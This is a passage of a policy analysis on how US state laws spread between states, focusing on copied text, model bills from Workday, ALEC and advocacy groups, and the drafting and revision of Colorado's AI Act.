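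DellaVigna and Kim conclude that geography was the best predictor from the 1950s to the 1990s and that party has been since. The change after 2000 is very clear, but geography's earlier lead is less clear because in the 1980s distance had a smaller coefficient than either party control or population and economy.

To illustrate the change, they simulated the spread of a policy that California introduced in 2000. With coefficients from the 1990s, the policy spread mainly through the West, and also to some distant states that resembled California. With coefficients from the 2010s, it went mostly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. The frontier AI laws fit the later pattern so far, since New York and Illinois, the two states that have followed California, are both under Democratic control. But two states are weak evidence, and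 both also have large economies and well-staffed legislatures.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether states under the same party might adopt the same laws simply because their voters want the same things. They added survey measures of voters' policy views to their model, along with migration between states as a rough indicator of how information flows. The coefficient for vote share in the 2000s and 2010s fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They infer that the influence comes from parties, not voters.

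#### When control changes hands

These are still correlations, so DellaVigna and Kim also ran an event study, which compares outcomes before and after an event, in this case a state's change from divided government to control by one party. That change doesn't alter the state's location or neighbours, or improve the evidence about any policy. If the state then starts adopting laws typical of the new governing party, the party is the likely reason.

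Researchers classified each policy as leaning left, right or neither, based on the voting patterns of the states that had already adopted it. Between 1990 and 2020, states changed to one-party control 118 times. In the four years after each change, the chance of adopting a policy that suited the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to one that suited its opponents, a large effect given that the average chance of adoption in any year is about 5 percent. Neutral policies were no more likely to pass than before. The 141 changes between 1950 and 1989 had no detectable partisan effect.

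From 2014, states could expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover more adults. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and about 90 percent afterwards. Republican-leaning states had more residents who stood to benefit, yet they were slower to join or stayed out. By contrast, when states first joined Medicaid in the 1960s, how they voted did not predict how soon they joined.

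A new subject can become partisan quickly. DellaVigna and Kim looked at 76 state policies on COVID-19, such as mask requirements and school closures, and found that party control predicted their spread especially well. Party control had not predicted the spread of earlier vaccination rules, which states had been adopting since 1980.

#### Effective and ineffective policies

States can learn from each other even if party control also affects which laws they adopt, so the most direct test for learning would be whether policies that worked spread differently from policies that didn't.

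DellaVigna and Kim could compare effective and ineffective policies only for a small part of their data, the policies that economists had evaluated in working papers. They rated a policy effective if the papers found good results, and ineffective if the results were null, negative or mixed. This gave them 19 effective and 18 ineffective policies for the 2000s and 2010s. Party control predicted the spread of both groups almost equally well in those decades, with coefficients of 0.59 and 0.62, but did not predict the spread of either group before 2000.

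This shows that states have divided by party even over policies with evidence of success. It does not show that legislators ignored success, because the comparison covers which states adopted a policy, not how many. An effective policy could spread to 40 states and an ineffective one to ten, and party could still predict the order of adoption in both cases.

Legislators also could not have read most of these evaluations before voting, although earlier studies may have existed. The papers behind the ratings date from 2012 to 2021, while the last recorded adoption of each evaluated policy was, on average, in about 2006. DellaVigna and Kim warn that they don't know how effective most of the 602 policies were, so they cannot assess the general role of effectiveness.

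Their main database also does not record repeals, and their model leaves out policies that fewer than five states adopted. A legislature that studied another state's law, decided it had failed and did nothing would barely show up in the data. Most research on diffusion has this problem because it starts from policies that spread, so it is much better at detecting imitation than decisions not to imitate.

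### Copied text and model bills

Legislatures that adopt another state's policy still have to decide how much of it to rewrite. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2018), Jansa, Hansen and Gray compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors and laws that let parents leave a newborn safely with the authorities. They scored each bill from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest match among laws other states had already passed.

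Less professional legislatures, meaning those with short sessions, low pay and few staff, copied more, as the researchers had expected. Their model predicts that a bill in New Hampshire, which had the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points higher than one in California, which had the most professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points.

A shortage of staff is the most plausible reason for copying. When Jansa and colleagues considered staff spending, session length and salaries together, only staff spending was still clearly associated with copying. They call this result suggestive, because it disappeared in a version of the model with weaker statistical assumptions.

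Legislatures that copy without enough staff can make mistakes. In 2014, Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from a model bill. But legislators can also work carefully on a law that closely matches another state's. Oklahoma's 2011 law on the use of deadly force in self-defence scored 88 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law, yet it made a major change by extending the protection to people at work.

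Later adopters had higher similarity scores than early ones. Jansa and colleagues think this fits a pattern in which states experiment at first and then settle on similar provisions, and learning could be part of that. But some of the increase may come from how they measured similarity. They gave each bill the score of its closest match among earlier texts, and the fortieth state to adopt a law has 39 earlier texts to match, while the second has only one.

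Six of the 12 policies had a model bill. Reynolds American, a tobacco company, supplied one on e-cigarette sales to minors, the computer maker Dell supplied one on recycling electronics, and an organisation for gay and lesbian students promoted one against bullying in schools. Bills on the policies with a model scored about nine points higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Jansa and colleagues allowed for other differences between the policies. With six policies in each group, it would be hard to isolate the effect of a model bill.

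The faulty Missouri text came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the best-known supplier of model bills. Since 1973, ALEC has brought conservative state legislators together with companies and advocacy groups to produce bills on subjects including compensation for asbestos victims and the right to use deadly force in self-defence. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez linked legislators' reliance on ALEC to a lack of time, staff and experience. This is consistent with what Jansa and colleagues found about copying from other states.

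A ready-made bill saves work, but it also suits legislators who already share the supplier's aims. Across the 12 policies, professional legislatures copied less than others, whether or not a model bill existed. They could evidently start from a supplied draft without copying all of it.

In their 2019 investigation *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of these became law.

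That is about 1 percent of the bills they examined. The true share is probably higher, because the program could not detect copying from model bills that their suppliers had kept private, and would have been less likely to flag thoroughly reworded bills. Even if the share were much higher, most bills would still have some other origin. Copied text also does not show that a bill's sponsors ignored results.

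DellaVigna and Kim name lobbyists and groups that supply draft bills, such as ALEC, as possible reasons for the growing influence of party, but leave the question open. The influence of these groups is easy to confuse with the influence of party, because a draft sent only to one party's legislators will also spread along party lines.

### Conditions for learning

None of this research measures learning and copying on a common scale, so it cannot establish that copying generally outweighs learning. Shipan and Volden came closest to a direct comparison, and the effect they attributed to learning lasted longer than the one they attributed to imitation. There is better evidence that, since about 2000, a state's governing party has predicted which laws it adopts better than its neighbours' actions have, and that legislatures with fewer resources have tended to take more of their text from elsewhere.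 How often those legislatures also looked at the results of earlier laws is unknown.

Learning was easiest to see in children's health insurance, where many governments were running different versions of a policy and could compare them using a simple figure. AI laws offer far less to compare. Legislators had no results from another law to set beside those of California's frontier law, and New York City's rules on hiring tools cover only one city and one use of AI.

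It is also harder to agree on what counts as success. For a law on hiring, legislators could look at how often applicants challenge an automated rejection and win, or whether rejection rates differ between groups, though companies hold much of that information. For a frontier AI law, the most important outcome is preventing a catastrophe. A year without one could mean that the law worked, that it was unnecessary, or that the danger had yet to arrive.

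States also have little time to learn from one another. The cities that Shipan and Volden studied had 25 years to watch one another. DellaVigna and Kim found that policies have spread faster since 2000, with more of them reaching between 11 and 20 states within ten years. This could mean that information travels faster, but it also leaves less time to evaluate a law before the next state votes on it.

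Staffing is less of an obstacle, at least for the frontier laws. California has the most professional legislature in the country, Illinois has a fairly professional one, and New York's has no limit on session length. The evidence from the 12 policies suggests that these states should be best able to rewrite a borrowed bill. A shortage of resources therefore probably does not explain why New York proposed to adopt California's text almost word for word.

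A regulator can still learn some things within a year or so, such as whether companies file the required reports, how much the work costs them and whether the reports contain anything it can act on. Legislators could most reasonably have used results like these by 2026, if they looked for them.

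## Where does the wording of American AI bills come from?

Three organisations with different aims have written model AI bills for legislators to introduce. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, promoted a draft on automated decisions in several states. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. ALEC, known for conservative model bills on other subjects, finalised a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

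In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) searched for text from these model drafts in 1,804 AI bills introduced in Congress, the states and Washington, D.C., between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They used fuzzy matching to compare sentences of at least ten words and scored each match from 0 to 100 percent. They called a bill "highly similar" to a draft if at least ten of the draft's sentences scored 80 percent or more against it.

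| Model bill | Matches in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington state 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington state 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

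These counts add up to 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total, if no bill matched two models. Most of the 1,804 bills had little reason to resemble any of the three models, since they dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, task forces and schools. Pham and colleagues put 319 bills in a category for consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, which is the closest to what the Workday and Lawyers' Committee drafts cover. Even if all 25 matches were in that category, they would make up only about 8 percent of it.

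The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in Congress in September 2024. It follows the Lawyers' Committee draft almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* that the draft explicitly served as the bill's foundation. The ACLU had a stake in the subject, because it endorsed Markey's bill and one of its lawyers publicly criticised Workday's draft. But the matching rule is explicit, so other researchers could repeat the count.

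Some of the matching bills may be older than the model they match. Four bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's draft date from 2023, and the committee published it in December of that year. Two of the four bills that match ALEC's model date from 2024, and most legislatures had finished their sessions that year before ALEC finalised its text in August. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's draft, which became public in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Workday had already shared its draft privately or had drawn on those bills to write it. A model bill can compile what legislators have already proposed, and in that case a match is weak evidence of who supplied the text.

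Matches with Workday's draft fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may partly explain the fall. It could also be chance, because the numbers are small and the data cover only part of 2025. If Pham and colleagues are right, legislators were avoiding a controversy, which is political learning; no state had tried the draft and found that it worked badly.

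### What the count misses

Pham and colleagues counted matches with only three model drafts, which is the biggest gap in their analysis. A bill copied entirely from another state's AI act would have appeared in the table only if that act also resembled one of the three drafts. The 1.4 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many AI bills legislators copied.

The method probably also misses some borrowing from the three models. Pham and colleagues shortened the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to an average of 23 percent of their original length, keeping the opening and the passages around words such as "artificial intelligence". They could easily have cut a passage on enforcement or penalties that doesn't mention AI, and long bills are the most likely to contain a complete regulatory scheme. They also used only the latest version of each bill, so the method would miss text that a sponsor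 took from a model and a committee later rewrote.

Requiring ten matching sentences guards against chance matches on stock legal phrases, but it also excludes bills that borrowed only a few important sentences. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, for example, fell below the threshold even though its sponsor had received Workday's draft and reporters found nearly identical key language in the bill. The threshold is also the same for short and long model bills, although ten sentences make up a larger share of a short one.

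### Copying between states

Eunji Emily Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found four kinds of similarity. Legislators reintroduced their own state's failed bills in later sessions, and they introduced near-duplicates within a single session. Bills in different states also used similar rhetoric. To a limited extent, states reused text from other states' earlier sessions. Kim concludes that similar text often reflects legislative routine and the wish to send a political signal, and less often direct diffusion.

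*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, covers the same subject, period and number of bills, so it probably comes from the same research. Only a two-sentence summary is public. According to it, copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions, while repetition within a state is common. The summary doesn't include the number of copied bills or the threshold for copying.

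These findings are compatible with the evidence that model bills have spread through several states. Pham and colleagues also found very few matches, but a small share of AI bills can still include some of the most ambitious ones.

Counting pairs of matching bills can make copying look extremely rare, even when legislators in ten states are voting on the same text. If ten states introduced the same bill in a set of 600 bills, the copies would account for only 45 of the 179,700 possible pairs, or 0.025 percent.

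The total also depends on what counts as an AI bill. For 2025, Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025*, while other trackers list more than 1,000. Gluck and colleagues' count is lower because they left out bills that mention AI only in passing, change criminal law, or cover subjects such as elections and housing. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI. They classified 61.7 percent as regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, meaning it set up a task force, study or report and created no substantive policy.

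Those procedural bills make copying look rarer because they add to the total number of bills but contain little to copy. They could also be a sign of learning, since a legislature that orders a study before regulating is at least asking for information. But a legislature can also order a study to look active while it postpones a decision.

Definitions matter more than their length suggests. If a bill of 200 sentences takes six definitions from another state, 97 percent of its text may be original, and it would fall short of a threshold of ten matching sentences. But one of those definitions could determine which companies have to comply.

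Both text studies also end in 2025, too early to include New York's adoption of California's frontier AI text or the Illinois law of July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third in what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set. Low rates of copying before 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how the frontier laws were written.

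### Workday's draft

One definition in Workday's draft limited the rules to tools that a company had developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. An employer whose software ranked 500 applicants could say that a manager made the final choice, and the rules might not apply.

The draft came to light in March 2024 through The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Reporters at The Record, an online news site, had obtained a copy marked confidential, which legislators and their aides had apparently shared widely. They found language closely resembling central parts of it in six bills, all introduced within six weeks:

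- New York and Washington state, 8 January 2024
- Connecticut and Rhode Island, 7 February
- Illinois, 8 February
- California, 15 February

The line about a controlling factor appeared in at least six states' bills with only slight differences in wording. Connecticut's version was especially important because Colorado's AI Act derives from it.

James Maroney, the state senator behind the Connecticut bill, said that Workday executives had sent him the model and that he had then considered their ideas. He added that the bill was still changing. In Washington state, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and several other technology companies, and had also spoken to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator with a similar bill. Her press release quoted Chandler Morse, a Workday lobbyist, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

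Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, but Pham and colleagues found three matching bills in Illinois, the most in any state, and one in Rhode Island. If the company's statement is accurate, the text reached those states some other way, perhaps from one legislator to another. Lobbying also did not always produce a bill. Morse told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals, but nobody had introduced a bill in Maryland by the time the story appeared.

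Advocates for workers' rights and civil liberties thought the draft would protect employers more than applicants. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, said the line about a controlling factor created "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The draft required companies to assess their own systems but did not require independent audits. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that, without audits, it would be hard to challenge an employer who claimed to be exempt. Such an employer would not have to tell applicants that it was using AI. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that workers could not sue.

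Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions controlled by AI and those in which an informed person uses AI but remains accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that, under the California bill, the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. Its argument for the distinction is reasonable, because a law that treated a spreadsheet with a sorting function like an automatic rejection system would burden employers for little benefit. But Workday also had an interest in how the law drew that distinction, because it was defending a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who said its software had led to his rejection for more than 100 jobs. Workday said the suit had no merit.

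None of the legislators quoted in The Record mentioned results from a law in force. Shavers wanted to avoid conflicting rules that companies would struggle to follow. Morse, too, asked legislators to settle on a common model quickly. Another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, told legislators in Washington state that most people who run for office don't think about AI as often as the company does. That is probably true, and it helps explain why a busy legislator would accept a draft from a company with its own specialists. The company came closest to a claim about outcomes when it used the phrase "tried and tested," but it was describing impact assessments in general and cited no figures on whether they had reduced discrimination.

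### The multistate working group

On 1 March 2024, a second Workday executive presented the company's ideas to a group of legislators from many states. Maroney had convened the group, called the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, and the Future of Privacy Forum organised it. The Forum is a think tank that gets more than 90 percent of its funding from the private sector. Any state legislator, public official or current member of their staff could join the group, and by that October it included more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

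Maroney chaired a bipartisan steering committee that chose the topics. Its members included the lead sponsors of major AI bills in Colorado, Texas and Virginia. Outside experts attended some meetings, and others were open only to lawmakers and their staff.

This could have been an excellent way to learn. A legislator with two aides and a part-time salary could question the sponsor of another state's bill directly, without waiting for a published evaluation. The Forum said it brought in academics and consumer advocates as well as companies. Members could also write bills without the Forum. Giovanni Capriglione of Texas sat on the steering committee, but Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, said that Capriglione wrote his state's bill with a conservative Texas think tank and held hearings there, and that the Forum had no part in it.

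There is also good reason to think the group spread a template. Maroney had earlier sponsored a privacy law that many other states copied, and The Record attributed this partly to the same working group. In late 2024, about 60 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January and then collect comments on them in online sessions, but added that a model by some members would not have the endorsement of the rest. The signatories included Maroney, Shavers and Bauer-Kahan, whose bills had all resembled Workday's draft.

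The letter's signatories cited as progress the laws that states had passed, including Colorado's, and said that 31 states had enacted AI laws or resolutions in 2024. They did not report what any of those laws had achieved. Their one lesson from outside AI was that social media had done harm while Congress failed to pass a modern privacy law. That supports acting early, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between an audit and an impact assessment.

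Polonetsky said the group offered a way to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. Uniform rules can help both companies and the people who have to understand their rights, but they leave states with fewer different results to compare.

Timing limits the case for learning more than the members' intentions do. They had been working together since 2022, and the Forum withdrew in February 2025. No state had a broad high-risk AI law in force during those years. Members could compare drafts, warn each other about opponents, and discuss narrower laws such as New York City's rules on hiring tools. The group may have been a good way to share evidence, but there was not yet much to share. Because its sessions were closed, it is also hard to establish how members used the evidence they had.

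The Forum left because of a political dispute. Opponents of state AI laws had accused it, among other things, of bringing European regulation to the United States. Polonetsky denied this and said the government grants critics had mentioned had not paid for the group. He announced the withdrawal to protect the Forum's reputation for neutrality.

### Which states pass AI laws

If states were following their neighbours, this might show up in adoption data even where the wording differed. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), tested this with 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They used the kind of adoption model that Berry and Berry had applied to lotteries. A state was no more likely to adopt an AI law after a neighbouring or politically similar state had adopted one. Neither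 kind of earlier adoption had a detectable effect on whether legislators introduced AI bills.

The result is too imprecise to rule out diffusion. In one version of the model, a neighbour's adoption had a coefficient of 0.86 and a standard error of 0.94. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a reduction of more than 60 percent in a state's odds of adoption to a fifteenfold increase. The researchers also counted any AI law as an adoption, whether it created a research partnership or restricted insurers' use of algorithms, so a state that followed its neighbour on facial recognition would have been hard to detect. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

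A state's own conditions better predicted whether it passed AI laws. States with larger economies were more likely to pass them, and states with high unemployment or inflation were less likely. There was weaker evidence that full Democratic control of the state government made passage more likely. The party difference was clearer in legislators' votes. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for bills to protect consumers, although most Republicans still did. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which aimed to attract investment or promote research.

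More recently, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, also found that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states were leading on AI legislation. Kim found that a bill was more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, or if it had many co-sponsors. So even a bill copied from a draft like Workday's, which could reach legislators in any state, still needs local support to pass.

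These results provide another explanation for why similar bills appeared in similar states. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois may have wanted to regulate automated decisions before anyone sent them a draft, and the draft may have mainly affected how they chose to regulate them. None of the results shows where the text of a successful bill came from.

### Borrowed guidance for schools

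State education departments have documented their sources better than legislatures have. Since 2023, many have published guidance on AI in schools, often with references. The guidance is not binding law, but it shows how officials in different states responded to the same new technology.

Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined guidance documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They traced 5,351 references to 328 sources and also compared the wording. One of the most frequent sources, cited in 28 of the 36 documents, was TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a toolkit with sample guidance. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

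The documents shared 6,239 ten-word phrases. This count overstates the amount of copying because the phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. A stricter comparison found 88 sentences that were nearly identical in two or more documents.

Officials also looked at other states' work. Twenty-one of the 36 documents cited at least one other state, with 61 citations in all. Most went to a few states that had published early, such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. But 53 of the 61 were only entries in reference lists, footnotes or lists of resources. In the other eight, officials took something specific and acknowledged it. For example, North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's model for how people and AI should share a task. Memon disclosed in the study having co-written Washington's guidance.

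Publishing early did not ensure that other states would cite a state's guidance. California published its guidance in September 2023, a month after Oregon, but only four states cited it. States in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart. Party control of the legislature also did not predict how a state handled the issues of fairness and responsible use that the researchers could test.

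Memon and colleagues say the citations suggest that states learn from one another, but they count taking up another state's ideas as learning. A citation of Washington's guidance doesn't show that officials knew what had happened in its classrooms, such as whether teachers followed the advice or cheating declined. The researchers suggest that departments short of time and expertise may have turned to outside organisations they regarded as experts. They also found that two-thirds of all the sources appeared in only one state's guidance, so even departments that borrowed heavily from TeachAI could be reading quite different sources.

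## What did other states learn from Colorado's AI Act?

Connecticut's SB 2 failed in 2024, but a closely related bill became law in Colorado. James Maroney had worked with Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, to write identical bills that other states or Congress could use as a framework, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, an article in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. Rodriguez introduced Colorado's version, SB 24-205, on 10 April 2024, and Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 two weeks later. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, then said he would veto SB 2. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, and Colorado's legislature passed his bill on 8 May, four weeks after he introduced it.

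The table compares SB 2, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* described it, with Colorado's act and the 2026 law that replaced it.

| | Connecticut SB 2, as passed by the Senate | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| AI systems covered | Those that make, or are a substantial factor in, an important decision about a person | The same | Those that "materially influence" such a decision |
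| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | The same | None |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Required of deployers | Not required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person | The same, with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
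| Ways to avoid a penalty | 60 days to fix a violation, until mid-2026; a defence for following a recognised risk framework | A defence for companies that follow such a framework and take steps to find and correct violations | 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

Connecticut's bill had the same structure and start date as Colorado's act, except that it also covered political deepfakes and workforce training. Connecticut's bill had drawn on Workday's draft. Rodriguez said in June 2024 that Colorado's risk-based approach largely followed the EU's (Iyer, 2024, *Colorado and Virginia Legislators Discuss Approaches to AI*).

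SB 24-205 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This meant treatment by an AI system that disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as race, even if no one intended it. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps a company could take to meet this duty. If a company took them, the law would presume it had used reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

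Developers had to give customers the information needed to assess a system, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and warn customers and the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Deployers had more duties than developers. For example, a letting company that used AI to score applicants would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment (a written study of the system's purpose, data and risks). It would also have had to check every year whether the system was discriminating, tell applicants that it was using AI, and let rejected applicants correct wrong data and appeal to a person.

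### Two years of revision

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but warned legislators in a letter that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with evidence-based recommendations. The attorney general's office, however, had testified that the bill contained too few safeguards. Polis told reporters that he was comfortable signing because the late start date left time for improvements, the Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

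Rodriguez made the first attempt to revise the act, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025. The bill would already have dropped the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, and put off the most expensive requirements until 2027. A Senate committee heard nine witnesses on 5 May, eight of them speaking for business groups, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025). Of those eight, five opposed the bill and three wanted changes. The ninth, a trade union lobbyist, was neutral. At Rodriguez's request, the committee voted five to two to shelve the bill.

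Polis called a special session that August, partly over a budget shortfall. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*. Negotiations broke down over a provision that would have let the state hold either the developer or the deployer of an AI system responsible for all the harm the system caused. Rodriguez then replaced the bill's 13 pages with a delay of the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, withdrew her name and blamed the large technology companies, which she said "don't want to be responsible" (Colorado Sun, 2025).

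In October 2025 Polis formed a closed-door working group of business, education, labour and civil-rights representatives. On 17 March 2026 the group announced unanimous support for replacing the act (The Sum & Substance, *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, 2026). It settled the argument about liability by dividing responsibility between developer and deployer according to each one's fault.

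Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, before legislators had introduced the new bill. One of its arguments was that the 2024 act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department objected that the duty to prevent unintended disparities would push companies to take race and sex into account, and that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to hold off enforcing the act, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. The judge's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

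Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

Weiser's office has since been writing the detailed rules. It published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. One difficult question is how much an AI system must affect a decision before the law applies. 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the office offered a low and a high threshold for comment. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In the Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) called this too vague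 to plan around. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported on 20 November that the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But under the April order, the attorney general cannot pursue any violation that occurs before a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and the court's docket showed no request by mid-November. The law may therefore be in effect but unenforceable for the first months of 2027.

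### The revisers' evidence

Colorado replaced its first act 47 days before it was due to take effect, so no rejected tenant had appealed under it and no company had reported a discriminatory system to the attorney general. Polis had counted on the long delay to give legislators time to improve the act, but the delay also meant they revised it without seeing how it worked.

Companies and state agencies could still react to the law before it took effect, and the best information from these early reactions came from the state's own preparations. In 2024 the legislature's analysts had assumed that the act would cost state agencies nothing, because most government systems followed fixed rules programmed by people. Software suppliers then began adding generative AI to ordinary office products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue those products and assess their risks, as Armstrong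 and Vivek (2026) explain in *SB 26-189*, the official cost estimate for the act's replacement. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that by August 2025 the state's budget director estimated that compliance would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis estimated up to $6 million.

Colorado officials revised a mistaken assumption after looking at their own systems, so they had learned something about the cost of preparing for the act. But this gave them no evidence about whether the act would reduce discrimination, or whether a cheaper law would reduce it as much.

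The largest numbers in the debate came from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. It forecast that Colorado could lose as many as 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in economic output in 2030 through the act's effects on developers and the wider technology sector. A separate estimate for companies that use AI assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, housing and health care, and put the loss at roughly 40,000 jobs. The model shows what a 1 percent rise in costs might do to the state's economy, but not whether the act would have caused that rise, which was the point in dispute. The report also left out most effects on consumers, so it had almost no way to measure any benefit.

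Young and colleagues did cite results from one older law in force, the EU's data protection regulation. After it took effect, the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17 to 26 percent, and each deal raised about 34 to 40 percent less than in the United States. This evidence of outcomes was available before the special session. But the EU regulation governs personal data in nearly every kind of business, while Colorado's act covered certain decisions about people. Young and colleagues used the figures to argue that regulation slows growth in general. Legislators could not have used them to decide whether to keep the impact assessments or the appeals.

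Some critics blamed the act for companies leaving the state, including Palantir, which decided in February 2026 to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Gazette reported that a departing technology company had named the act as a concern and compared it to the EU's. A law can drive a company away before it takes effect, but one departure is weak evidence of a general effect, because companies have several reasons to move and may prefer to mention a law they dislike.

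Almost all of this evidence was about costs, and most of it came from the businesses that would bear them. Supporters could point to discrimination in background checks, job application screening and car insurance, but they had little chance to measure what the act would do about it. Kjersten Forseth, the union lobbyist at the 2025 hearing, said workers did not know when or how companies were using AI on them, because the companies would not say. The act would have required companies to tell them. Revising the act before it took effect therefore favoured businesses, which could already estimate their losses.

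In its veto request, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also complained that nobody had comprehensively studied gaps in existing law before Rodriguez introduced the bill. Two and a half years later, Crenshaw objected that Weiser's office had not estimated what its new rules would cost. Both complaints are reasonable and suggest that Colorado had little systematic evidence at either stage.

### Improvement or retreat

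PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the Act's replacement as an improvement that shifts the focus from the technology to its results. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the state gave up: the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

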